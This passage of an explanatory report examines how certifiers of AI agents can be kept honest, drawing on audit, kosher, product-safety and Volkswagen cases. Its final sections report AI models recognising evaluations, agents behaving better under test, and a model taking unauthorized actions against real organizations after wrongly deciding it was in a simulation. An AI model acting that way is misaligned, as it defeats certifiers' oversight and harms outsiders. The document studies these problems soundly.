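Even a careful buyer would have had trouble noticing the repetition that the leak revealed. Vendors usually share SOC 2 reports in confidence, so a buyer sees one vendor's report at a time, and a well-written template looks normal on its own. The repetition became visible only when someone could compare hundreds of reports.

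## Changing who picks, pays and backs the certifier

The best evidence that certifiers become more honest when they are chosen and paid differently comes from factories in India. Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. In 2009, the state's environmental regulator let a team of economists change this for about half of the eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results.

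### The Gujarat experiment

The old system had formal safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so the fee F in Strausz's model was lower than the inspection cost k. At those prices, an honest auditor lost money and had no future profit to protect, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

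The economists randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left the old system in place for one of them. For the other, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a common pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
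- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated auditors' readings at some plants still under the old system. There, 29 percent of the auditors' results falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent over it. The new system cut false passes by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest auditors.

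Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the drop as 28 percent. The estimate partly reflects a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The regulator reserves its harshest penalties for those plants, so honest audits seem to have changed behavior mainly where a bad result risked severe punishment.

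Because the four changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. A higher fee alone, for example, doesn't stop an auditor from taking the money and skipping the measurements. They estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than before, while pay rose by only 21,000.

Two comparisons offer clues about the separate effects. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if one of their clients had recently had a repeat check. Neither comparison was randomized, but both suggest that checking and rewarding accuracy matter, not only the choice of auditor.

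Gujarat reformed its audits in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new rules require checks on the auditors' work. The plants still pay, but the cost is fixed. An applicant can therefore pay for its own certification without much harm, as long as it can't choose the certifier or negotiate the price.

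A certifier of AI agents could copy all of this, but Gujarat's audits are compulsory. A company that dislikes the auditor assigned to its agent can go without the mark or apply to a more lenient certifier. Random assignment would probably last only if large buyers or insurers required it.

### Kosher certification

Kosher certification in the United States uses the payment arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Food companies choose and pay the agencies that certify their products, and the government does little to supervise those agencies. The law professor Timothy Lytton nevertheless considers it a successful model of private certification.

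The Forward's *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food* cites estimates that 40 to 65 percent of the meat sold as kosher in New York City in the early 1900s was not kosher. Lytton's *Kosher* (2013) describes the early industry as notorious for price-fixing, racketeering and murder. By the late 1930s, the city and state had 16 kosher inspectors for 18,000 food establishments, according to an account from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The industry reformed as independent agencies grew, and more than 300 certifiers now operate.

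Lytton gives much of the credit to expert customers. About 8 percent of kosher consumers are religiously observant and eat only kosher food. They often find problems, report them to the agencies and pass on the agencies' warnings, according to The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* (2013).

These customers also change how certifiers compete. An agency caught lowering its standards can lose its reputation and then its clients. After a scandal at Doheny, a kosher meat seller in Los Angeles, a rival agency quickly took over some of the accounts held by Doheny's certifier. To restore confidence, Doheny's certifier called in auditors from a third agency, the Orthodox Union.

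The agencies also depend on one another. An agency that certifies a cookie relies on whichever agency certified the shortening in it, and would share the embarrassment if the shortening turned out to contain lard. It therefore checks the other agency's work (Food Safety News, 2013). All the major agencies certify both ingredients and finished products, so each checks other agencies' work and has its own checked.

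This history covers one industry, and it can't separate the causes any better than the Gujarat experiment could. Many people who run kosher agencies also believe in the rules they enforce, which may matter as much as any incentive.

A mark for AI agents can easily have competing certifiers, but competition rewards strictness only if somebody notices which certifiers are strict. Security researchers and the security teams of large companies would be the nearest equivalent to observant kosher consumers, but they can test only the agents they have access to. Unlike observant consumers, who want the food to actually be kosher, many corporate buyers mainly want the vendor to have a certificate.

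Mutual dependence is more promising because companies often build agents on other companies' platforms. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents and a platform for building them, is certified under AIUC-1. Customers who build on the platform start with up to 75 percent of the certification requirements already met, according to the company's guide to the standard, *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* (Limebear). The Italian property site Immobiliare.it got its agent certified in four weeks and needed less than two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. A kosher agency certifying a product would check a rival agency's work on the ingredients. Here the same scheme certifies both the platform and the agent, so no rival certifier has a reason to look for mistakes in the part they share.

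### How AIUC-1 divides the work

AIUC-1 has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them optional. They cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Certification starts with a review that finds gaps in the company's safeguards, which the company then fixes. AIUC tests the agent on thousands of simulated cases modeled on real incidents. The outside auditor returns only once a year.

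Schellman, an accounting firm that specializes in technology audits, was the first authorized auditor. The British standards body BSI also offers the audit of controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and the accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced its full accreditation in November. Applicants can therefore compare auditors and choose one. Sensiba says the auditor works with the client throughout the process, including to identify gaps. This is convenient for the client, but the auditor may later have to judge repairs that it helped to plan.

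Companies can't shop around for the technical tests, because AIUC runs them itself. This is an advantage over SOC 2, and it fits Strausz's finding that one large certifier can be easier to keep honest than several small ones. AIUC says that it issues the certificate, but Limebear says that the auditor decides whether to issue it. The discrepancy matters because a company hoping for leniency will pressure whoever decides.

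The table compares AIUC-1 with the Gujarat reforms.

| Change in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | AIUC does all the technical testing, but the company picks its auditor |
| Flat fee from a common pool | None; the company is the customer |
| Repeat checks by independent colleges | Quarterly retests, which AIUC runs itself |
| Pay for accuracy | Insurance losses, if a certified agent causes a covered harm |

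The certified companies include the legal AI company Harvey and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable, according to KPMG, which was the first of the four largest accounting firms to have an agent certified. Fieldguide, whose agents help accountants carry out audits, earned its certificate through Schellman in May (CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026)). KPMG's agent went through more than 900 tests, CFO Dive reports, while ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835. Different agents need different tests, and a larger number of tests doesn't by itself prove more about conduct.

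Established institutions also support AIUC-1. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added it to its public registry in June. An October partnership with the AICPA combines it with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The AICPA brings its peer review, but SOC 2 clients choose and pay their auditors too. The AICPA also has an interest in the new service's spread, since its members can earn fees from it.

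### Whether insurance makes a certifier strict

AIUC's main answer to the conflict of interest is insurance. AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to combine insurance, audits and certification (Fortune (2025)). Its founders argue that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The show notes for Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, an interview with one of the founders and a Schellman executive, make the same argument, that the tester has "skin in the game", and mention a link to the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Credit rating agencies had no comparable exposure before 2008, because investors bore the losses on the products the agencies rated.

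How strict this makes a certifier depends on which losses it pays for. Suppose an agent that breaks the rules causes the following harm in an average year, and its maker's policy has a $100,000 deductible per claim. The figures are invented.

| Harm | Average yearly cost | The policy pays |
|---|---|---|
| Many small errors, each below the deductible | $200,000 | $0 |
| A 2 percent chance of a $10 million claim | $200,000 | $198,000 |
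| Harm to outsiders who never win damages | $500,000 | $0 |

The insurer pays for 22 percent of the harm. It has a strong reason to test for whatever could lead to the $10 million claim, but little reason to care about improper refunds of $80 each or about people the agent defrauds who never find out which company was responsible.

AIUC may also bear only a small part of the covered losses. Its policies cover up to $50 million and other insurers back them, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The money AIUC had raised at launch couldn't have paid one full claim. If AIUC kept 10 percent of the risk in the example, its expected loss would be $19,800 a year. The certifier in the earlier examples makes $20,000 a year on each client after inspection costs, so it would still gain $200 a year by certifying this agent, even without any income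 from premiums.

The insurers that carry the other 90 percent are better placed to insist on strict testing, because they earn nothing from certificates. They can demand the full test results and withdraw if claims mount. But large claims are rare, so it may take years to tell whether losses are due to poor testing or chance.

Even an insurer that carries all the risk can accept a bad agent. If it expects to pay out $198,000 a year, it can charge a premium of $230,000 and make a profit, just as car insurers do with reckless drivers. If the agent handles payments badly, it can also exclude them from the policy. Carrying the risk gives the insurer a reason to find out how risky an agent is, but it can respond by charging more or covering less and still grant the badge. People who rely on the badge would learn more if the insurer published the premium per million dollars of cover, along with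 the exclusions.

Insurance could make a bigger difference if the mark required it. A startup with only $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, so if it doesn't comply and faces the example's 2 percent annual chance of a claim, it can expect to pay $20,000 a year. With compulsory insurance, it would pay about $200,000 a year in premium and deductible, assuming the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. If complying reduces the chance of a claim to 0.2 percent, a compliant startup would pay about $20,000 a year with insurance, instead of $2,000 without it. Insurance therefore raises the annual cost of carrying the mark by $180,000 for the noncompliant startup and by $18,000 for the compliant one, which widens the window in which the mark stays honest by $162,000.

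This only works if the insurer can tell the two startups apart. If it can't, it charges both the same premium, which acts like a higher certification fee and does nothing to distinguish them. Insurance also gives the bearer less reason to be careful, since the insurer pays most of a large claim.

AIUC-1 certification makes a company eligible for insurance but doesn't seem to require the company to buy it. ElevenLabs says it was the first company to have an active policy based on the certification. The policy covers mistakes such as giving a customer wrong information. If a certified company buys no policy, its agent's failures cost the insurers nothing.

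Fire safety, the other successful case in Lytton's *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, had a better arrangement. Fire insurers helped pay for the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, the forerunner of today's UL. Because they insured buildings, they paid for the damage when a faulty lamp started a fire, whether or not anyone sued the lamp's maker. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a mark backed by the insurers of the banks, shops and households that agents might harm. These insurers would pay for many of the losses that the agent's maker doesn't.

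### Who writes the standard

AIUC also writes the standard it tests against. A demanding new requirement may put off applicants, and each lost applicant means a lost fee and perhaps premium. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, who argues that combining these roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

Companies that hold the certificate also help write its rules. UiPath is a founding technical contributor, according to TechIntelPro, and ElevenLabs contributes to the requirements for voice agents. Both know the technology well, but they have an interest in requirements that their products already meet. A consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large American companies also helps shape the standard. Many of their employers buy AI agents and would benefit from strict rules. KPMG is joining too, so not all of the consortium's members are simply customers.

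The standard is weakest in some of the same areas as the insurance. Zeltser points out that documents alone can satisfy requirements on safety and harm to society. The society requirements concern misuse for cyberattacks and catastrophes, whose victims would mostly be outsiders. Both the agent's maker and an insurer that covers only the maker have little reason to demand better evidence that those requirements are met.

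AIUC could fix part of this fairly cheaply. Several audit firms now do AIUC-1 work, so AIUC could assign them at random and set their fees. It could also pay another laboratory to repeat a random fifth of its technical tests and publish the differences. If a full inspection costs $30,000, as in the earlier example, the repeat tests would add about $6,000 to the cost of each certificate.

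## Accreditation of certifiers and test laboratories

Another way to keep a certifier honest is to have an accreditation body inspect it and the laboratories that test the products. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have written a separate standard for each kind of organization.

| Organization | What it does | Standard it must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Test laboratory | Tests a product and reports the results | ISO/IEC 17025 |
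| Product certifier | Decides whether the product may carry the mark | ISO/IEC 17065 |
| Management-system certifier | Decides whether a company's procedures meet a standard | ISO/IEC 17021 |
| Accreditation body | Checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 17011 |

National accreditation bodies evaluate one another and agree to accept one another's work. A buyer in Spain can therefore rely on a report from an accredited laboratory in South Korea without knowing anything else about it.

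Each EU country has a single accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete for clients. The United States has several, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American radio equipment, accepts four of them for laboratories in the country, according to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026). Laboratories pay for their accreditation, so accreditors have the same kind of conflict of interest that certifiers have with their clients. It is probably milder for accreditors, because each has many clients and would risk all its income to please one of them.

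### What assessors can and can't find

Assessors who visit a laboratory check the training of its staff, the calibration of its instruments and the evidence that its methods work. They watch some tests, trace old reports back to the raw data, and ask who could pressure the staff to change a result. The laboratory must also show how its results compare with those of other laboratories. At a certifier, assessors read the files on past decisions and may accompany its auditors to a client. Under FCC rules, both laboratories and certifiers must be reassessed at least every two years.

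Assessment visits are a good way to find incompetence, but a laboratory that cheats can behave well for the few days they last. The assessors see only a small share of its work, and they can't easily tell whether the sample a manufacturer sent in is the same as the product sold in shops.

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) requires accredited laboratories to test children's products. In January, CPSC (2026) stopped accepting tests from four laboratories in China. Investigators had found that one, Shenzhen GTT, had falsified reports and moved its facilities without disclosing the move. Two others had broken testing rules and lost their accreditation, one temporarily, without telling the commission. The fourth had certified furniture that later failed an independent tip-over test, which could reflect fraud or poor work.

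The accreditation system had worked in the two cases of lost accreditation, but the regulator that relied on it didn't learn of the losses. Official findings can also take years to have an effect. In June 2021, a Chinese government body penalized another laboratory, Shenzhen LCS, for offenses that included issuing false test reports. CPSC first withdrew its acceptance of that laboratory in December 2023, and later concluded that a manufacturer had compromised the laboratory's testing.

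### The FCC's "bad labs"

The FCC has dropped many more laboratories than the CPSC has, but for a different reason. Phones, routers and many other devices that emit radio waves need a certificate before anyone can sell them in the United States. The FCC recognizes about 600 laboratories to test such devices and 39 private certifiers to approve them.

In May 2025, the FCC barred laboratories and certifiers that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. Prohibited entities include the governments of countries that the United States classes as foreign adversaries, and companies on several federal security lists. A stake of 10 percent counts as ownership. By April 2026, the FCC had withdrawn, refused or declined to renew its recognition of 23 laboratories, which it calls "bad labs". They include joint ventures that UL and the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland run with a Chinese state-owned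 inspection group.

The FCC dropped these laboratories because of who owned or controlled them, which is not evidence that any of them falsified a result. It is concerned that laboratories see confidential designs before products launch, and that a government could force them to hand over those designs or approve insecure equipment. Accreditation was never meant to detect this risk, and the FCC notes that accreditation bodies don't consider national security. The only accreditation bodies it recognizes for laboratories in China are American.

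On October 29, 2026, the FCC went further and voted to bar all laboratories and certifiers in countries that deny equal treatment to American ones. The ban is due to take effect in December 2028. According to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026), laboratories in China tested 82 percent of the electronics concerned in 2025, and those in the United States tested about 4 percent. According to an April 2026 FCC news release, the agency followed a similar rule until 2015.

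| Action | Laboratories affected | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC, January 2026 | 4 | Falsified or unreliable reports, hidden loss of accreditation, failed retest |
| FCC, by April 2026 | 23 | Ownership or control |
| FCC, from December 2028 | All those in countries without reciprocal treatment | Location |

A laboratory's location affects its honesty somewhat, because the FCC can compel an American laboratory to answer questions but has struggled even to serve legal papers on some foreign companies. But the new rule will withdraw recognition from Chinese laboratories even if their records are perfect, and it lets a careless laboratory in a country with an agreement stay recognized until the problem is discovered. Several companies in the testing business had urged the FCC to investigate suspicious laboratories and certifiers more closely, some as an alternative to banning whole countries.

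In April the FCC adopted some measures that deal directly with false results. It is setting up a confidential channel for people in the industry to report violations, and will publish significant failures found in products already on sale. It also clarified that a laboratory that submits false results may be breaking both the accreditation standard and the FCC's rule on truthful statements.

Certifiers already have to retest a sample of the products they have approved, usually about 5 percent a year. Retesting alone therefore puts p, the chance of catching a false bearer in the separating condition, at about one in 20 at most. It may be lower, since the certifier can ask the manufacturer for the sample, and the manufacturer can pick a good one. The FCC considered barring certifiers from ruling on results from laboratories with the same owner but did not adopt the proposal, so one company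 can own both the laboratory that tests a device and the certifier that approves it.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary American label for the security of smart home devices such as cameras and baby monitors. The government announced it in July 2023, the FCC adopted the rules in March 2024, and the program launched in January 2025. As of early December 2026, no product carries the mark. Olivia Trusty, the FCC commissioner in charge of the program, wants labels on products in 2027, according to *FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley.

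Part of the delay came from a dispute over UL, which the FCC chose as lead administrator in December 2024 to coordinate the certifiers and recommend standards and test procedures. After President Trump made Brendan Carr FCC chairman, Carr ordered an inquiry into the China ties of UL and other administrators. The inquiry became public in June 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency cited UL's laboratories in China and its partnership with a Chinese firm. As with the 23 laboratories, the stated concern was ties to China, not the accuracy of UL's tests.

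Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, objected that the FCC could simply require UL to test outside China. UL withdrew on December 19, 2025, saying it had delivered many of the program's foundations and mentioning "other considerations". It isn't clear whether the inquiry influenced the decision, according to Nextgov/FCW's *UL Solutions withdraws as lead admin for FCC cyber label program*. In April 2026 the FCC replaced UL with the ioXt Alliance, an American nonprofit that certifies the security of connected devices (FCC, 2026).

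A less political cause of delay is that the program needs accredited certifiers, and nobody can accredit them yet. A certifier may approve labels only after gaining ISO/IEC 17065 accreditation for this program. It can't apply until the FCC has set up accreditation with its recognized accreditation bodies, and the assessors will need security standards and test procedures to assess it against. As of October 2026, the FCC still had to settle both.

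Meanwhile, the FCC has been giving certifiers "conditional approval". It had approved 11 by January 2026, one of which had since withdrawn, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces 20-Business Day Filing Window* (2026). It added two more in August. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026), none of them can yet authorize a label. They also may not present their selection as a government endorsement.

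The FCC is also deciding how long a certificate should last. An advisory committee recommended five years, to spare manufacturers the expense of frequent renewals. *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) reports that the FCC bureau running the program prefers three, because it fears that five would leave consumers with outdated protection. UL's certificate for AI products also lasts three years.

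### The PIP breast implants

Even a competent certifier that follows the rules can miss a fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to several hundred thousand women worldwide. For most of the 2000s, it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved file. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and a court later sentenced the founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

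The implants carried the CE mark, which for a product this risky required an outside assessment. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a notified body authorized by Germany. TÜV Rheinland examined the design file and audited PIP's quality system. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced each visit in advance. It didn't examine PIP's business records or test the implants. Mas told the police that he had the evidence hidden before the auditors arrived.

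Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the German courts asked the European Court of Justice what a notified body had to do. The court answered in February 2017 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all the steps necessary to find out if there were signs that a device might not meet the rules. The court let national law decide when a certifier that fails in its duties must compensate patients. In June 2017, Germany's highest civil court dismissed Schmitt's claim.

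French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court set that reversal aside in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris court of appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent and liable from September 2006. The judges gave weight to the fact that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it was making. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that it was also a victim of PIP's deception.

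Women relied on the mark to protect them from deception by the manufacturer, so the fact that a certifier can be deceived is hardly a defense of it. But TÜV Rheinland's accreditation or official status couldn't have solved the problem, because an assessor would have compared its work with the rules, which didn't generally require the checks that would have exposed PIP. The EU has since changed those rules to require notified bodies to test samples of such devices and to visit their makers unannounced at least once every five years.

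The prospect of paying damages gave TÜV Rheinland little reason to check more carefully at the time. The Paris ruling came 11 years after the fraud was discovered, and lawyers could not have predicted it with confidence.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The most widely available accredited certificate for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, also concerns a company's procedures. The standard, published in December 2023, requires the company to assess its AI's risks and effects on people, monitor its systems, and correct problems.

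For a company with a refund agent, meeting the standard means considering the risk of improper refunds, choosing safeguards and checking whether they work. The standard sets no limit on improper refunds. An auditor may read the company's own test results but doesn't have to test the agent. A company can therefore keep its certificate while its agent makes mistakes, as long as the company finds them and responds as its procedures require. The certificate may also cover only part of the company, so a buyer needs to check that it includes the relevant team and product.

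ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for the certifiers that grant these certificates. They must already meet ISO/IEC 17021, which bars them from certifying a management system they helped design. The newer standard covers what their auditors need to know about AI and how long an audit should take, which should mean fewer audits by people who don't understand the technology. But the auditors still examine management systems, and a company that hides evidence from an expert in AI governance can still pass, as PIP did with experts in medical devices.

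Anyone can sell an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without accreditation, so a careful buyer looks for the name of the accreditation body and checks with it. AIUC, by contrast, appears to authorize the firms that audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, so an auditor's "accreditation" doesn't mean that a national body has assessed its work.

### What a laboratory for AI conduct would need

A laboratory would have to test an agent to vouch for how it behaves. It could be accredited to do this under ISO/IEC 17025, even with a method it developed itself, if it showed that the method suits its purpose. For a test of conduct, the laboratory would at least have to show that the test catches agents known to misbehave and passes agents known to comply. It would be harder to show that the results also predict what an agent does with real customers.

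The laboratory would also have to state its uncertainty. Suppose laboratory A makes 3,000 improper refund requests and the agent pays six of them, a rate of 0.2 percent. The margin of error from chance alone is about 0.16 percentage points. Laboratory B tests the same agent with the same number of requests, but its testers tell more convincing stories. The agent pays 30 of them, or 1 percent, with a margin of about 0.36 points.

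Accreditors use comparisons like this to find out whether laboratories can be trusted. A common score divides the difference between two results by their combined margin of error:

E = |x₁ − x₂| / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results and U₁ and U₂ the margins. A score of up to 1 means that the stated margins can account for the difference. In the example,

E = 0.8 / √(0.16² + 0.36²) ≈ 2

so the laboratories disagree by twice as much as they should. Neither has made an arithmetical mistake. Their margins cover the luck of the draw among requests of one kind, but leave out the choice of what kind of request to make.

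To bring the score down to 1, each laboratory would have to state a margin of about 0.57 points. With a margin that wide, neither could tell whether the agent met a standard that allowed improper refunds in at most 0.5 percent of cases. More requests wouldn't help, because they reduce only the error due to chance. The laboratories would have to agree on how persuasive the requests should be, how many times to try each one, and what tools and instructions the agent has.

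Test laboratories would also need something to practice on. Chemistry laboratories test their methods on samples whose composition is known. The equivalent here could be a frozen copy of an agent with a planted fault, such as paying any customer who mentions a death in the family. An organizer could send the copy to ten laboratories and see which of them found the fault. The copy has to be frozen because an agent that runs on a company's servers may change between tests.

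### How much of this exists

NIST, the American standards agency, is well placed to develop such a system because it already runs one of the four laboratory accreditation programs that the FCC accepts. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published draft practices for automated tests of language models. In February, it published a report on statistical methods for stating the uncertainty of the results and started an initiative on standards for AI agents. These are useful parts of a test method, but they don't include criteria for how an agent must behave to pass.

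In January 2025, NIST reported tests of whether instructions hidden in an agent's data could make it carry out an attacker's task. The best existing attack worked 11 percent of the time, while new attacks written for the model being tested worked 81 percent of the time. A laboratory using the old attacks and one using the new ones would have given the same agent very different reports, even if both had followed their written procedures perfectly.

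In joint exercises in 2024 and 2025, government AI safety institutes from several countries ran the same tests on the same models to find out where their results differed and why. One of the exercises covered agents. These exercises resemble the comparisons that accredited laboratories take part in, but their purpose was to improve the testing methods, and no laboratory risked losing its recognition.

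No accreditation body appears to offer a general program for testing the conduct of AI agents yet. Such a body could start with narrow claims that laboratories can check in the same way, such as whether an agent admits to being an AI when asked a fixed set of questions, or whether its payment limit holds when it tries to overspend. Accreditation for such tests would be worth having if the certificate named them, so that readers didn't take it to cover more.

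## Whether passing a test predicts conduct in use

Even an honest, competent laboratory can produce misleading results if the product can recognize the test. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose engine software detected the official emissions test and applied the pollution controls fully only during it. The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but the cars polluted more on the road.

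### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The discovery was partly accidental. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to use American diesel cars to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. It hired engineers at West Virginia University for about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016).

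*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the engineers checked three cars for faults, fitted them with portable measuring equipment, and drove them over five Californian routes that included highways, city streets and mountain roads. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars in its own laboratory. The table compares their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, with the legal limit.

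| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| B | 5 to 20 times the limit | Less than half the limit |
| C | Within the limit, except about 10 times over it on mountain roads | Not tested |

WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that Volkswagen made cars A and B. Their engines were already warm when the road tests began, which should have made their emissions lower than in the laboratory. The engineers also drove car B nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. It averaged six times the emissions limit on the highway but stayed within the limit on some flat stretches at a steady speed. A gentle road test could therefore have missed the problem too.

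Volkswagen's engineers admitted the deception to California's regulator in September 2015, more than two years after the road tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, nearly half a million of them in the United States.

American regulators already checked some cars after they went on sale and had found nothing wrong. The official test follows the same speed schedule every time, with the car on rollers, so a car that could recognize the test would have kept passing it. Quarterly retests of an AI agent, such as those AIUC-1 requires, have the same weakness if the agent can recognize all of them. From 2017, the European Union instead required new car models to pass a test on the road.

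### What a clean result proves

Suppose a certifier runs n independent tests of an agent and finds no violations. If the agent's true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. When n is large, the limit is approximately

3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 5,000 simulated conversations, the limit is 0.06 percent. An agent that handles a million conversations a day could therefore commit 600 violations a day and still have a 5 percent chance of a perfect score. To bring the limit down to one violation per million conversations, the certifier would need about three million clean tests.

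The tests also have to be independent. If the 5,000 conversations consist of 50 stories with 100 slightly different wordings each, an agent that handles one wording of a story well will probably handle the others well too. In the worst case, the certifier has in effect run only 50 tests, and the limit is about 6 percent.

The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. Let u be the share of real conversations that are unlike anything in the test. The test provides no information about them, so the agent could break the rules in every one. The upper limit on its overall violation rate is then

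(1 − u) × 3/n + u

If u is 1 percent, 5,000 clean tests give a limit of 1.06 percent, and no number of extra tests of the same kind can bring it below 1 percent. The certifier would learn more from finding out what the conversations missing from the tests are like than from running another 5,000 of the same tests.

The error can also go the other way. Testers often choose requests that are much harder to refuse than the average customer's, so the agent may do better in real use than the limit suggests. But someone has to judge how the test conversations compare with real ones, because the formula doesn't account for the difference.

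### How well models recognize a test

AI models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of 413 evaluations and 333 real interactions and asked which kind each one was. For a randomly chosen pair with one transcript of each kind, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three large American companies in the study did better than its predecessors, and all 12 models are older than the best models of late 2026. Needham and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 transcripts and found scores of up to 83 percent overall and 95 percent for transcripts of agents at work.

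These scores measure how well a model can recognize a test when asked. Unprompted, a model may not assess whether it is being tested, or it may behave the same either way. The scores also depend somewhat on the material. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies accounted for 11 percent of the variation in how test-like the real transcripts seemed.

One way to check whether a model recognizes tests unprompted is to count how often it mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam did this about equally often in safety evaluations and in live traffic, except in an evaluation that tried to trick it into breaking its rules. That is mildly reassuring, but the report acknowledges that a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes six models whose internal activity differed enough between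 test prompts and ordinary ones for a simple statistical classifier to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognizing a test affects what its models do. An investigator reviewed transcripts of behavioral audits using tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, as cited in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), reports that awareness of a test was linked to a concrete choice in 43 percent of the transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reveals little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't correct the audit results for the effect.

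Models don't always behave better when they think they are being tested. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity exercise for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which made cars cleaner when it detected a test, Mythos 5 did more harm when it wrongly concluded that it was in one.

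Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. That advice is sensible for certifiers too. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so its belief that it was in a simulation may have been partly an excuse.

For a mark, the worrying case is an agent that behaves better under test. Suppose it recognizes a share a of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but behaves as usual in the rest and in real use. Only n(1 − a) of the tests then provide any information, so the limit after a clean result rises to

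3 / (n(1 − a))

If the agent recognizes 90 percent of 5,000 tests, the upper limit on its violation rate is 0.6 percent, or up to 6,000 violations a day instead of 600. If it recognizes all of them, as Volkswagen's cars did, a clean result sets no limit. Nobody has measured what share of its tests a certified agent recognizes, and the recognition scores above can't be substituted for that figure.

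### Wording, fines and deadlines

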